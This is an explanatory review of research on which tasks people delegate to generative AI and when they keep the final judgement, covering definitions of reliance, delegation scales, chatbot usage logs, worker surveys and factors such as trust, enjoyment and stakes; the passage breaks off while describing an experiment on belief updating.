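# Which tasks people delegate to generative AI and when they keep the final judgement

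## What it means to delegate a task and keep the final judgement

Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text, images or code in response to requests in ordinary language. People use them for work they would otherwise do themselves or pass to a colleague, and they often hand over only part of it. Someone may ask for a draft and rewrite half of it, or have the AI sort documents and then make the decision themselves. Human-AI interaction research, which draws on computer science and psychology, studies how people decide what to hand over and what to keep. Researchers in the field use terms such as delegation, reliance, trust and control, but they do not all define them the same way.

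For example, a teacher has to write a quiz, draft feedback on thirty essays, and give each essay a mark. A chatbot could do some or all of each task.

### Before the output and after it

Delegation is giving the AI a task, or part of one, to carry out. A teacher delegates when she asks for twelve quiz questions on photosynthesis, before she has seen any of them. Reliance is acting on an output, as when she puts one of those questions on the quiz. The final judgement comes between the two and is the decision to accept, change or reject an output before it takes effect. A quiz question takes effect when pupils read it, and a mark takes effect when it enters the school's records.

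In one trivia tournament, teams could stop an AI from answering for them and still use its advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament, which put 23 experienced quiz players into teams with AI agents from a pool of 16. On "tossup" questions, any player, human or AI, could buzz in and answer for the team. The humans did not see the AI's answer in advance, and if they distrusted an AI, they could only mute it for the rest of the game. On "bonus" questions, the humans first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two AI teammates, and then gave the final answer. One team immediately asked to mute an AI that had buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", at 90% confidence, on a question whose answer was Christ. Under the rules, a muted AI's suggestions still appeared in the bonus rounds.

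Other papers use these terms differently. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses "delegation" to mean accepting an AI's answer, which is reliance in the sense above. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes much more in its definition, such as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability (having to answer to others for the result). That definition suits a contract between organisations better than it suits the teacher. She can ask for thirty draft comments and remain responsible for all of them, and parents will still bring their complaints to her.

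Trust is an attitude, whereas delegating a task and keeping the final judgement are actions. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) points out that a worker may think an agent highly accurate and still keep a task because it matters to her personally or because a mistake would be serious. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 people with engineering backgrounds a series of AI answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust and then chose what they would do on a similar task: reject the AI, use it and verify, or delegate fully. A trust rating one point above a person's own average went with roughly fifteen times the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation. Yet in 172 of the 217 high-trust cases, people chose to verify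 or reject.

Doing the work is also different from having authority over the result. The chatbot could write all thirty comments while the teacher decides which ones pupils see, or she could write every comment herself and let the school's software choose which ones go out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right, on paper, to decide, and real authority, which lies with whoever controls the information and the initiative. A teacher who picks one of three marks that a chatbot proposed has formal authority over the mark, but it is less clear how much real authority she has.

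### Two ways to be wrong

A person deciding whether to accept an AI output can make two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure both, uses the same definitions.

| | The teacher accepts it | The teacher rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The quiz question and its answer are right** | Appropriate reliance: a good question goes on the quiz | Underreliance: she discards a good question and writes another |
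| **The quiz question or its answer is wrong** | Overreliance: the mistake reaches the class | Appropriate rejection: she catches the mistake |

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the distinction between overreliance and underreliance to Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote about the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation in 1997. The same paper also defines overreliance more broadly, to include delegating a task that should not have been delegated at all, whatever the quality of the output. The table does not cover such cases.

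How often someone accepts AI outputs is weak evidence of which cell she is in. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows this with a calculation that also applies to the quiz. Suppose the chatbot writes an answer key for twelve true-or-false questions and gets eight right. The teacher keeps eight of its answers and changes four, so her acceptance rate is two-thirds. If the four she changes are the wrong ones, all twelve of her answers are correct. If those four were right, she has made them wrong and kept the chatbot's four mistakes, so only four of her answers are correct.

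Some researchers define over-reliance more strictly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts only cases where the person first had the right answer and then switched to the AI's wrong one. Gor and colleagues used a similar definition and reported 1.7% over-reliance and 3.9% under-reliance. This definition ties the error to the AI's influence, but it requires the person to have answered first, and a teacher who asks a chatbot for a quiz usually hasn't written her own to compare.

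All of this assumes that the output can be right or wrong, as a true-or-false answer key can. A comment on an essay can be inaccurate too, but even an accurate one may be discouraging, and two good teachers may disagree about whether to send it. Marks fall in between, because a marking scheme determines some of them and leaves others open to judgement.

Rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one are seldom equally harmful. The stakes of a task are the harm that follows if a wrong output is used, and who bears it. A teacher who uses a faulty quiz question has to apologise in the next lesson, whereas a wrong mark on a final assessment harms the pupil. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) treats overreliance as the worse error for ASHAs, community health workers in India. An ASHA who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training and her supervisors,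 but one who follows an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This argument depends on a sound fallback, so it is weaker for a teacher marking her thirtieth essay at midnight, when her unaided judgement may not be very good either.

### Two scales, and what they leave out

Researchers have used scales to record how people would divide a task with AI. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, used four degrees of delegation for 100 tasks, from brushing one's teeth to ordering airstrikes. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, created the five-level Human Agency Scale so that American workers could rate tasks from their own jobs.

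| Level | Wording, shortened for Lubars and Tan | The teacher's feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **Lubars and Tan** | | |
| Human only | The person does the task with no AI assistance | She writes every comment |
| Human leads | The person does most of it; the AI offers help when appropriate | She writes; the chatbot points out an error she missed |
| AI leads | The AI performs the task but asks for suggestions or confirmation | The chatbot writes; she confirms |
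| AI only | The AI decides and acts with no human involvement | Comments go straight to pupils |
| **Human Agency Scale** | | |
| H1 | "AI agent handles the task entirely on its own" | Comments go straight to pupils |
| H2 | "AI agent needs minimal human input for optimal performance" | She supplies the marking scheme and little else |
| H3 | "AI agent and human form equal partnership, outperforming either alone" | Drafts pass back and forth |
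| H4 | "AI agent requires human input to successfully complete the task" | It cannot finish without her notes on each essay |
| H5 | "AI agent cannot function without continuous human involvement" | She steers it line by line |

A high number means more AI involvement in Lubars and Tan's analysis, but more human involvement on the Human Agency Scale. Lubars and Tan scored "human only" as 1 and "AI only" as 4, although their questionnaire listed the options in the reverse order.

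When the AI drafts and a person approves, the task fits fairly clearly under "AI leads" on the older scale, because that option includes asking the person for confirmation. The label is awkward for a teacher who reads every drafted comment and throws out a third of them, since most people would say she was leading. Lubars and Tan themselves recommended that later surveys offer finer choices for shared control.

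A teacher who approves AI-drafted comments could be at different levels of the Human Agency Scale. If approval takes ten seconds, the arrangement looks like H2. If the comments are useless until the teacher has corrected them, it is H4. The level depends on the work involved because Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration with the AI would be *needed* to complete the task effectively, and a veto can take very little. They asked separately how much workers *wanted* the AI to do. The survey included the wish to control high-stakes decisions as one of the reasons a worker could tick for needing collaboration.

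A single number cannot show both how much the AI does and who decides. For example, two teachers might have chatbots write all their comments, but one reads each comment before it goes out while the other uses a platform that releases them automatically. The AI's share of the writing is the same for both. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) argue for describing delegation along four dimensions: execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Their survey of 289 American adults gives the idea some support. People who would let the AI lead also wanted it to do more of the task. However, how much collaboration they thought a task needed did not predict how much they wanted the AI to do, after controlling for trust, leadership and other factors.

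The survey's evidence is weakest on authority, because no rating question covered that dimension. The evidence comes from written answers about how the AI should perform a task, and only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or the final decision for the person. One respondent wanted an appointment-booking agent to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The others may have been content to let the AI decide, or may have assumed that their approval would be required.

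### What each kind of evidence can show

Survey researchers can ask the teacher whether she would let an AI award marks, even if she has never tried it, and can ask people the same question about hundreds of other tasks, more than any other method can cover. But her answer has no consequences for her. Wheeler and colleagues note that preferences may change once people experience real errors and benefits, and *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) warns that stated preferences about whole tasks may not match the choices people make while working. Shao and colleagues add that workers who fear for their jobs may not answer candidly. Even an honest answer can be vague. "Use with verification", the most popular choice in the experiment by Chiatti and colleagues, could mean glancing at one moment of a video or working out the whole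 answer again.

Usage logs record what people typed and what the system returned, so they do not rely on people to remember and report their use accurately. They do not show what happens outside the chat. A log contains the teacher's request for thirty comments and the comments themselves, but not whether she sent them unread, rewrote them or deleted them. It also leaves out work she never thought of giving to a chatbot, such as awarding marks. Shao and colleagues found that the ten occupations with the strongest wish for automation made up only 1.26% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, in the winter of 2024–25. They suspect that logs over-represent early adopters. That is plausible, but the share could also be low because those occupations employ few people.

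Chiatti and colleagues propose a more detailed log that would record how much of a task a person hands over, what she inspects or edits afterwards, and whether she takes back control when something goes wrong. They have not yet built it. Even this log would not show that a teacher had checked a quiz question if she read it, knew it was right and clicked nothing.

An interviewer can ask the teacher about this. She might explain that she reads the comments for her weakest pupils closely and skims the rest, a pattern that a rating scale would not have captured. Interviews can show why people do things and in what order, but not reliably how common a practice is, because they usually involve few people. They also depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. One worker told Shao and colleagues, in a recorded answer about using AI at work, "I review every answer because we cannot rely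 on its accuracy." That may be true, but nobody observed the worker doing it, and a teacher talking to a stranger about pupils' marks has good reason to say the same.

In a controlled experiment, the researcher knows the right answer and can record a person's own answer before showing them the AI's. Gor and colleagues could therefore see when a suggestion corrected a team's answer and when it misled the team, although the teams also discussed each question a second time, so some changes of mind may owe more to the discussion than to the AI. But the players were trivia enthusiasts competing for points on questions that the organisers had designed to be hard for both humans and machines, so the error rates do not carry over to a classroom. An experimenter could easily run a similar test on the teacher's answer key. Her feedback would be much harder to test, because someone would first have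 to decide which comments were right. And if the experimenter gives her the chatbot's marks, the results cannot show whether she would have asked for them herself.

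## What people hand over to generative AI in practice

People ask chatbots for information and advice somewhat more often than they ask them to produce something, but at work the reverse is true. The most detailed evidence for both patterns comes from the companies that run the chatbots, because they can sort a million conversations by what the user seemed to want.

### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) analyses one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A language model classified each message, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context. Nobody on the research team read the messages, but the team compared the model's labels with people's labels on a public collection of conversations. The sample covers only consumer plans, not business, enterprise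 or education accounts, so it misses much of what people do with ChatGPT at work. Most of the authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 29% of ChatGPT messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice, 24% were requests for information, and 24% were about writing. Writing made up 40% of work-related messages. About two-thirds of all writing messages were requests to edit, translate, summarise or otherwise work on text the user had supplied. A teacher who pastes in her own comment and asks for kinder wording hands over less than one who asks for a comment from scratch, and she already knows what the comment should say.

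In the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a regular report on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classified each conversation by its main output, using more than 30 types. The data cover the ordinary chat product and Cowork, a newer product for longer tasks. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The table compares these results with OpenAI's for the kinds of work that people most often associate with chatbots.

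| | ChatGPT, all messages | ChatGPT, work messages | Claude chat and Cowork, work conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting and editing | 24% | 40% | Documents and reports 20%, email drafts 7% |
| Summarising | Part of the row above | Part of the row above | 6%, together with analyses |
| Seeking information | 19.3% | 6.7% | Explanations 9% |
| Generating ideas | 9.1% | 9.3% | – |
| Making decisions | 8.5% | 10.6% | – |

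The columns do not add up to 100%, and the ChatGPT rows can overlap because the writing figures are sorted by topic and the last three rows by work activity. The work activities come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what jobs involve. This difference in sorting is also why information-seeking is 19.3% here but 24% by topic. Anthropic's column has gaps because Claude does not output decisions. The closest output types are recommendations and plans, which a person may or may not act on.

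"Making decisions and solving problems" was the most common or second most common activity in ChatGPT messages from every occupational group for which Chatterji and colleagues could rank at least two activities. The label describes the work that a message is part of, so a message can get it without ChatGPT deciding anything. A manager choosing between two suppliers might ask for a list of their drawbacks, or might ask which one to pick and then follow its advice. Both messages would probably get the same label.

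Idea generation and summarising are more prominent in surveys than in the logs. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 32% of people used AI to generate ideas, 31% to interpret, translate or summarise information, and 27% for administrative tasks. These results do not contradict the logs. The Census Bureau counted people, so someone who asks for ideas once a month counts as much as someone who asks every hour. OpenAI counted messages, most of which come from heavy users.

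### Whole tasks and shared ones

These categories don't show whether the person handed over a whole task or worked through it with the AI. Researchers have tried to measure that separately, but they have distinguished the two in different ways.

Chatterji and colleagues divided messages into asking, doing and expressing. In asking messages, the user wants information or advice to help them understand or decide something. In doing messages, the user wants an output that the model mostly creates, such as a report or a piece of code. Expressing covers messages where the user wants neither. Overall, 49% of messages were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing. Among work-related messages, 56% were doing and 35% asking. Asking made up 47% of work messages in computer-related occupations, compared with 32% in non-professional ones.

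A Doing request may, however, delegate only part of a task. One of OpenAI's examples is a request to make an email more formal. The sender has already decided whom to write to and what to say, and will presumably read the new version before sending it. By the definition in the previous section, she has delegated only a small part of the task.

Anthropic instead divides conversations into automation and augmentation. A conversation counts as automation if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to complete it ("translate this document"), or mainly sends back corrections ("make it more casual"). It counts as augmentation if the user is learning something, iterating on a task or getting feedback on their own work. Sending back corrections is hard to distinguish from iterating, so a conversation in which someone rejects three versions of an email and accepts the fourth can count as automation,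 even though the user made the final judgement on each version. The automated share is therefore a poor guide to how many people have given up final judgement.

A newer measure rates how much autonomy Claude had in a conversation from 1 to 5. Claude assigns the rating itself, when Anthropic has it answer a fixed set of questions about every sampled conversation. Calculations and translations score lowest, while apps, games and presentations score highest. A person who has a forty-page contract translated does none of the translating, but the original text settles most of what the translation should say. Someone who asks for a website in one sentence leaves Claude to choose the layout, the colours and most of the words. The score reflects how many choices are left open, which is closer to handing over judgement than the amount of labour is. It doesn't cover decisions made after the conversation,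 such as whether to put the website online.

### Chat, agents and the trend since 2025

People can delegate much more or less of the same request depending on the product they use. Anthropic compared its chat products with Claude Code, an agent that can read and change files and run programs on a user's computer. In the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article, the user and Claude went back and forth 13 times, while in the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post, the user wrote a single prompt.

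Across all outputs, Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher for autonomy. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more when doing the same kind of task, and the rest from a different mix of tasks. Claude Code users choose stronger models more often, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions that used its Sonnet model. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. Who chooses the product may also matter. People who use Claude Code for blog posts may be unusually willing to delegate, or may have prepared detailed instructions and source files beforehand, work that may not be visible in a single prompt.

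The trend since 2025 looks different in chat and in agents. In ChatGPT, asking and doing were level in July 2024, but by late June 2025 asking had risen to 51.6% and doing had fallen to 34.6%. On Claude.ai, automated conversations overtook augmented ones in Anthropic's September 2025 report, but by November they had fallen back to 45%, with augmented ones at 52%. Anthropic describes this reversal as broad-based. The augmented share was 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Anthropic's June report gives no overall figure.

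The slight rise in collaboration in these numbers may partly reflect people moving some of their most delegated work out of the chat window over the same period. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers had switched to coding tools and agents. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a similar shift of coding from Claude.ai to Anthropic's API, which lets software send requests to Claude. If the people who delegate most leave chat, the average remaining conversation will look more collaborative even if nobody has changed how they work.

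The API figures are also hard to interpret. Automated use dominated in November 2025, as one would expect when programs send the requests, then fell sharply in February 2026. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Since the chat figures may have drifted because users left, neither series is good evidence that people became more or less willing to delegate.

The use of agents shows delegation more directly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and, increasingly, for office work. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The paper describes most use as production, such as fixing bugs, drafting documents and analysing data, rather than consultation. Testing and validating code is also a common use, so some users delegate part of the checking along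 with the work.

The requests have also become larger. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request from a small random sample of individual users who allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of these users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more of human work rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Some of the increase may reflect heavier use, because every additional request is another chance to cross the threshold. The estimates also don't measure whether people got what they asked for or kept the results. In an earlier set of Claude data, from November 2025, success rates fell as the work became more complex, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*.

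Even with agents, people rarely stop after one request. The first message in a Codex conversation was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for over an hour's work. People seem to hand over a large task and then ask for smaller corrections, which suggests that they look at the results.

Checking agents' work becomes harder as the volume grows. At OpenAI, 28.6% of employees who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point in a single week in June 2026. About two-thirds of outside users never ran more than one at a time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026, agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the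 agents, so they judge a good deal of the work without reading it in full.

Both companies sell these agents and their staff can use them at very little cost, so their use is a poor guide to other workplaces. In the four weeks to June 11, 2026, fewer than 1% of the individual accounts active on ChatGPT or Codex had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of the accounts in organisations. Most people were still working in a chat window. In OpenAI's 2026 data on consumer accounts, people were more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT to carry out a task when using it at work as when using it outside work. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) acknowledges that such data understate workplace use, because they exclude Codex and the enterprise plans.

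### How much of a task workers hand over

Researchers can't tell from a usage log whether a worker put an AI-written paragraph into a two-paragraph email or a fifty-page report, so they have to ask the worker.

Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) is based on a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in July 2026. Ipsos (2026) drew 1,747 adults from a panel recruited at random by postal address. Of these, 1,106 were in work, and Ipsos removed three for poor-quality answers. The remaining workers said, for each of ten common tasks such as analysing data and maintaining records, whether they did the task, whether they used AI for it, how much of it the AI did and how heavily they edited the result.

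AI did most or all of the task for 10% of people who design software or computer systems, and for less than 7% of people who do each of the other nine tasks. These are shares of everyone who does the task, including people who never use AI for it. Among software and systems designers, 57% use AI for that work, so a little under one in five of those users let it do most or all of the job. Even in this occupation, where agents are most established, AI usually did only part of the task for its users.

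The survey also found that workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with only minor edits, including just 6% that they left completely unchanged. They revised 27% more extensively, and majorly reworked or mostly redid 5%. These percentages have a different base, AI-assisted tasks, so a person who uses AI for five of the ten tasks counts five times, and someone who uses it for none is not counted. Each answer also sums up a person's experience with a whole type of task, so the results describe people's habits more than they count documents.

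Light editing shows that people accept much of what they receive, but not how they decided to accept it. The 66% would include a worker who checks every number in a summary against the original and finds nothing to correct, as well as one who only changes the greeting in a message before sending it. Epoch AI warns that the amount of editing does not measure quality, and it found no consistent relationship between editing and time saved.

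Workers reported saving time on 37% of tasks when AI did part of the work and on 53% when it did most or all of it. Full delegation may save more time, or people may hand over whole tasks only where they already know the AI does well. About one task in six took longer than before, regardless of how people divided the work.

The survey's headline result is harder to reconcile with its other results. One in five workers said that AI now handles most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to pass to a colleague or contractor. For data analysis alone, 7.1% of all respondents said so, which is more than the share of people doing data analysis who said that AI does most or all of it. The most likely explanation is that the two questions cover different work. For example, an analyst who used to send her charts to a contractor may now send them to a chatbot, while still doing most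 of the analysis herself.

### Whether people delegate only low-stakes work

People seem to give AI some work that matters, not just trivial tasks. Tax-related conversations with Claude were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Users ask more medical questions and seek more investment advice at weekends. PPC Land's account of Anthropic's data for early 2026 describes growing use of the API to monitor trading positions and propose specific investments, largely without a human in the individual exchanges. In Epoch AI's survey, uptake was highest for designing software and lowest for maintaining records, which sounds like the more routine task.

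A weaker claim is more plausible. People may bring serious matters to AI but hand over less than they do with minor ones, asking for advice and making the decision themselves. The large share of asking in ChatGPT's logs fits this, as does Anthropic's finding that users take about one and a half times as many turns in conversations about the tasks of better-paid occupations. But people also ask for advice about recipes, and better-paid work may need more turns because it is longer or more complex.

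Stakes are hard to judge from a conversation because they depend on what happens afterwards. Suppose a teacher pastes in a pupil's file and asks for a one-page summary. She may want to remember the pupil's name and hobbies before a parents' evening, or she may be about to recommend that he repeat the year. If the summary leaves out a term of illness, she would be somewhat embarrassed at the parents' evening, but the same omission could lead to him being wrongly held back. The request, the output and the length of the conversation could be identical in both cases. Anthropic notes that its output categories do not show what an output is for, so it adds a label for work, coursework or personal use. That label would not distinguish the teacher's two summaries, since both are for work.

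Other quantities in the logs are no better as substitutes. Ranking tasks by length, which Johnston and colleagues estimate, would put a weekend spent building a game above a one-line change to a hospital's booking system. Pay and computing cost can mislead too. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet Claude conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as much text as those about statistical assistants' tasks. A short question about a dose takes little computing to answer, but a wrong answer could do more harm than a badly formatted spreadsheet.

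Preference surveys ask people directly about stakes, but not about what they did with a particular output, which only they can report. Anthropic has already linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions, and the results it published in June 2026 cover users' jobs, skills and expectations of AI. Researchers could use the same method to ask users what depended on an output and whether they checked it before using it.

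## What makes a task seem suitable for delegation

People are more willing to delegate a task when they trust AI to do it well, and less willing when they enjoy the task or think it needs social or creative skill. The role of stakes is less clear. People want less automation in emotional support than in travel planning, but their answers to direct questions about risk only weakly predict how much of a task they would hand over.

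### Four factors and a hundred tasks

Lubars and Tan proposed that four factors explain which tasks people prefer to delegate to AI. Motivation is the person's reason for doing the task, such as enjoying it, wanting to master it or valuing the result. Difficulty includes the effort, expertise and skills the task requires, and how confident people are that a human can do it. Risk includes the chance of failure, the harm it would cause and whether someone would be held accountable for it. Trust is the belief that the AI can do the task reliably and will act in the person's interests, and it also includes the need for an explanation. The researchers expected people to delegate difficult tasks and keep the ones they cared about, and expected trust to matter most when the risk was high.

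The researchers tested this with 100 tasks and two surveys on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the personal survey, respondents imagined doing a task themselves. In the expert survey, they imagined asking a qualified person to do it, so the researchers left out the questions on motivation. Each respondent rated one task, and the researchers collected 992 usable responses, or four to five per task in each survey.

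Respondents in both surveys most often preferred that the person lead and the AI help. No task had an average preference for full automation. But respondents often disagreed about the same task, and in the personal survey their agreement was barely better than chance. Two of the most divisive tasks were cleaning the house and breaking up with a romantic partner.

The table shows how each component correlated with the amount of AI involvement people wanted. A positive number means that people who rated the component higher tended to want more AI involvement.

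| Factor | Component | Personal survey | Expert survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The AI's ability | 0.520 | 0.593 |
| Trust | The AI protects my interests and values | 0.481 | 0.522 |
| Trust | Need for an explanation | – | – |
| Difficulty | Social skills required | −0.303 | −0.294 |
| Difficulty | Creativity required | −0.223 | −0.290 |
| Difficulty | Confidence in the human's ability | – | −0.160 |
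| Difficulty | Effort required | – | (−0.124) |
| Difficulty | Expertise required | – | (−0.120) |
| Risk | Uncertainty | – | (−0.135) |
| Risk | Accountability | – | (−0.123) |
| Risk | Harm from failure | – | (−0.106) |
| Motivation | Value of the result | (−0.126) | Not asked |
| Motivation | Enjoyment or interest | (−0.104) | Not asked |
| Motivation | Wish to master the task | – | Not asked |

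A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant. Figures in brackets were significant only before the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They ran 25 tests, and at the usual threshold about one in twenty looks significant by chance, so they applied a stricter threshold. No component of risk or motivation met it.

Risk may still affect people's preferences. With about 500 responses to the expert survey, a correlation had to reach roughly 0.14 to be statistically significant, and the one for uncertainty fell just short. All three risk correlations in that survey had the expected sign, but even the largest would account for less than 2% of the variation in preferences, compared with about 35% for trust in the AI's ability.

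### Two larger surveys

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about a total of 844 tasks from their own jobs. Before saying how much they wanted AI to do a task, workers rated how much they enjoyed it and how worried they would be about losing their job. For 46.1% of tasks, the average automation preference was above the midpoint of the five-point scale, which the researchers count as a positive attitude. Only 7.1% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and only 6.2% averaged 2 or less. When workers were at least moderately in favour of automating a task, the reason they chose most often was to free up time for more valuable work (69%).

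The researchers also compared the workers' levels on the Human Agency Scale with those of 52 AI experts, who judged how much human involvement each task required given the technology of the time. The two groups chose the same level for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level, meaning more human involvement, for 47.5% and a lower one for about a quarter. An equal partnership (H3) was the workers' most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts thought AI could handle most tasks entirely on its own in 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents.

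Shao and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for more human agency than the technology requires. The gap could also be a disagreement about the facts, because the scale is about how much collaboration a task *needs*. The experts knew more about AI than the workers did, but less about the tasks. For example, a travel agent may know of awkward customers and exceptions to the rules that an AI researcher would not think of.

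Wheeler and colleagues extended the questions beyond paid work. Their 289 American respondents each rated nine scenarios, one chosen at random from the five in each of nine areas of life. For each scenario, they said how much of the task they would want AI to do, from none (0) to all (4).

| Area of life | Average automation preference |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
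| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Mental health had clearly the lowest average, with 31.8% of respondents answering "none". The other averages are within half a point of each other, but respondents disagreed a good deal within each category. Personal finance, for example, ranked in the middle but had the second-highest share of "none" answers (18.7%) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%). The respondents were keen users of AI, and 88% called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about it, so the general public might well give lower figures.

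### Enjoyment and other motives

Workers tend to want less automation of tasks they enjoy. Across tasks in Shao and colleagues' survey, preference for automation had a correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with worry about losing one's job. These correlations are stronger than those for motivation in the 2019 survey, perhaps because averaging several people's ratings of each task reduces the noise in individual answers. Wheeler and colleagues found a similar effect outside work. People who worried that automating a task would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted slightly less automation, even after the researchers controlled for trust and other factors.

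Two of the tasks in the 2019 survey show how motivation can outweigh risk. Respondents considered scheduling an important business meeting riskier than reading bedtime stories to their child, but they would have let AI lead on the scheduling and kept the lead on the reading. They rated the two tasks similarly in most other respects, but their average motivation was 4.8 out of 5 for reading the stories and 2.6 for scheduling the meeting. Lubars and Tan conclude that motivation appears to have determined who would lead. Only about five people rated each task, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration than as evidence.

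Creative workers give the clearest example of people keeping work they care about. In the survey by Shao and colleagues, only 17.1% of tasks in arts, design and media had a positive average rating for automation, and writing stories and articles was among the tasks editors least wanted to automate. One worker in the sector hoped AI would make the workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation."

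A task that is a chore for one person can be part of another's profession. Travel clerks gave tracing lost baggage an average of 1.5 out of 5, the joint lowest of all 844 tasks. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents wanted the most automation in travel, where the scenarios included lost baggage. The comparison is loose because the study doesn't give a separate average for baggage, but the owner of a missing suitcase would understandably feel differently from the clerk whose job is to find it.

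### Difficulty and subjective judgement

In the 2019 survey, people wanted less AI involvement in tasks they thought required more social skill or creativity. The effort a task required had no clear relationship with delegation. These results contradict the idea that people delegate the tasks they find hard. The one exception was in the expert survey, where people wanted more AI involvement if they were less confident that a qualified human could do the task. In the personal survey, people's confidence in their own ability made no significant difference.

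People may also disagree about what a good result is in social and creative tasks. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, as finding that people rely less on algorithms for tasks they see as subjective than for tasks they see as objective. This would explain why people want less automation in emotional support and creative work, and why editors were the only occupation in which workers mostly chose the highest level of human agency.

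Other results fit less well. Choosing a restaurant is a matter of taste, but restaurant recommendations are one of the scenarios in the travel group. The 20 tasks that workers least wanted to automate include examining accounts for accuracy, calculating the capacity of equipment and cataloguing library books, which all follow fairly strict rules. Some of these rankings may be due to chance. Shao and colleagues collected about 7,000 ratings before filtering, or at most about eight per task on average, so two or three unusual people could put a task on the list. Still, it would be odd for so many rule-bound tasks to make the list if subjectivity were the main thing people cared about.

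Whether a task seems suitable for delegation may also depend on how a person sees it. A teacher who thinks of marking essays as applying a scheme might call it objective and be happy to delegate it, while a colleague who thinks of marking the same essays as judging a pupil's progress might keep it.

People may delegate subjective tasks less because they trust AI less with them. In the 2019 survey, people had less confidence in the AI's ability when a task required social or creative skill. If they delegate less because of low confidence, they might delegate more of these tasks as AI gets better at them. But someone who wants a birthday card to sound like her would still have a reason to write it herself.

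### Trust and beliefs about accuracy

Trust was the strongest predictor in both surveys that measured it. Wheeler and colleagues found that each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with a 0.473-point higher preference for automation. The estimate controls for factors including privacy concerns, expected savings, previous use of AI for the task and general attitude to AI, all of which had much weaker relationships with that preference.

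The link between trust and delegation is less informative than it sounds. The same people said how much of a task they wanted AI to do and, twelve items later in the questionnaire, rated how much they trusted an AI agent "to complete this task for you". The two questions are similar enough that a person might answer them in much the same way. It is also unclear whether trust came first, since someone who wants to be rid of a chore may persuade themselves to trust an AI with it.

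The automation question also asked people to assume that AI could do the task completely. Anyone who took this literally should have set aside doubts about the AI's ability. Since trust still mattered so much, respondents either ignored this assumption or were thinking of something besides ability, such as whose interests the AI would serve.

An experiment in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* helps show where beliefs about an AI's ability come from. In it, 240 people used the same simulated assistant for three kinds of task, with ten rounds of each. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30% for spotting grammar errors, 60% for planning a day trip and 90% for answering questions about pictures, and they varied the order of the tasks. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer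 and the correct one, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

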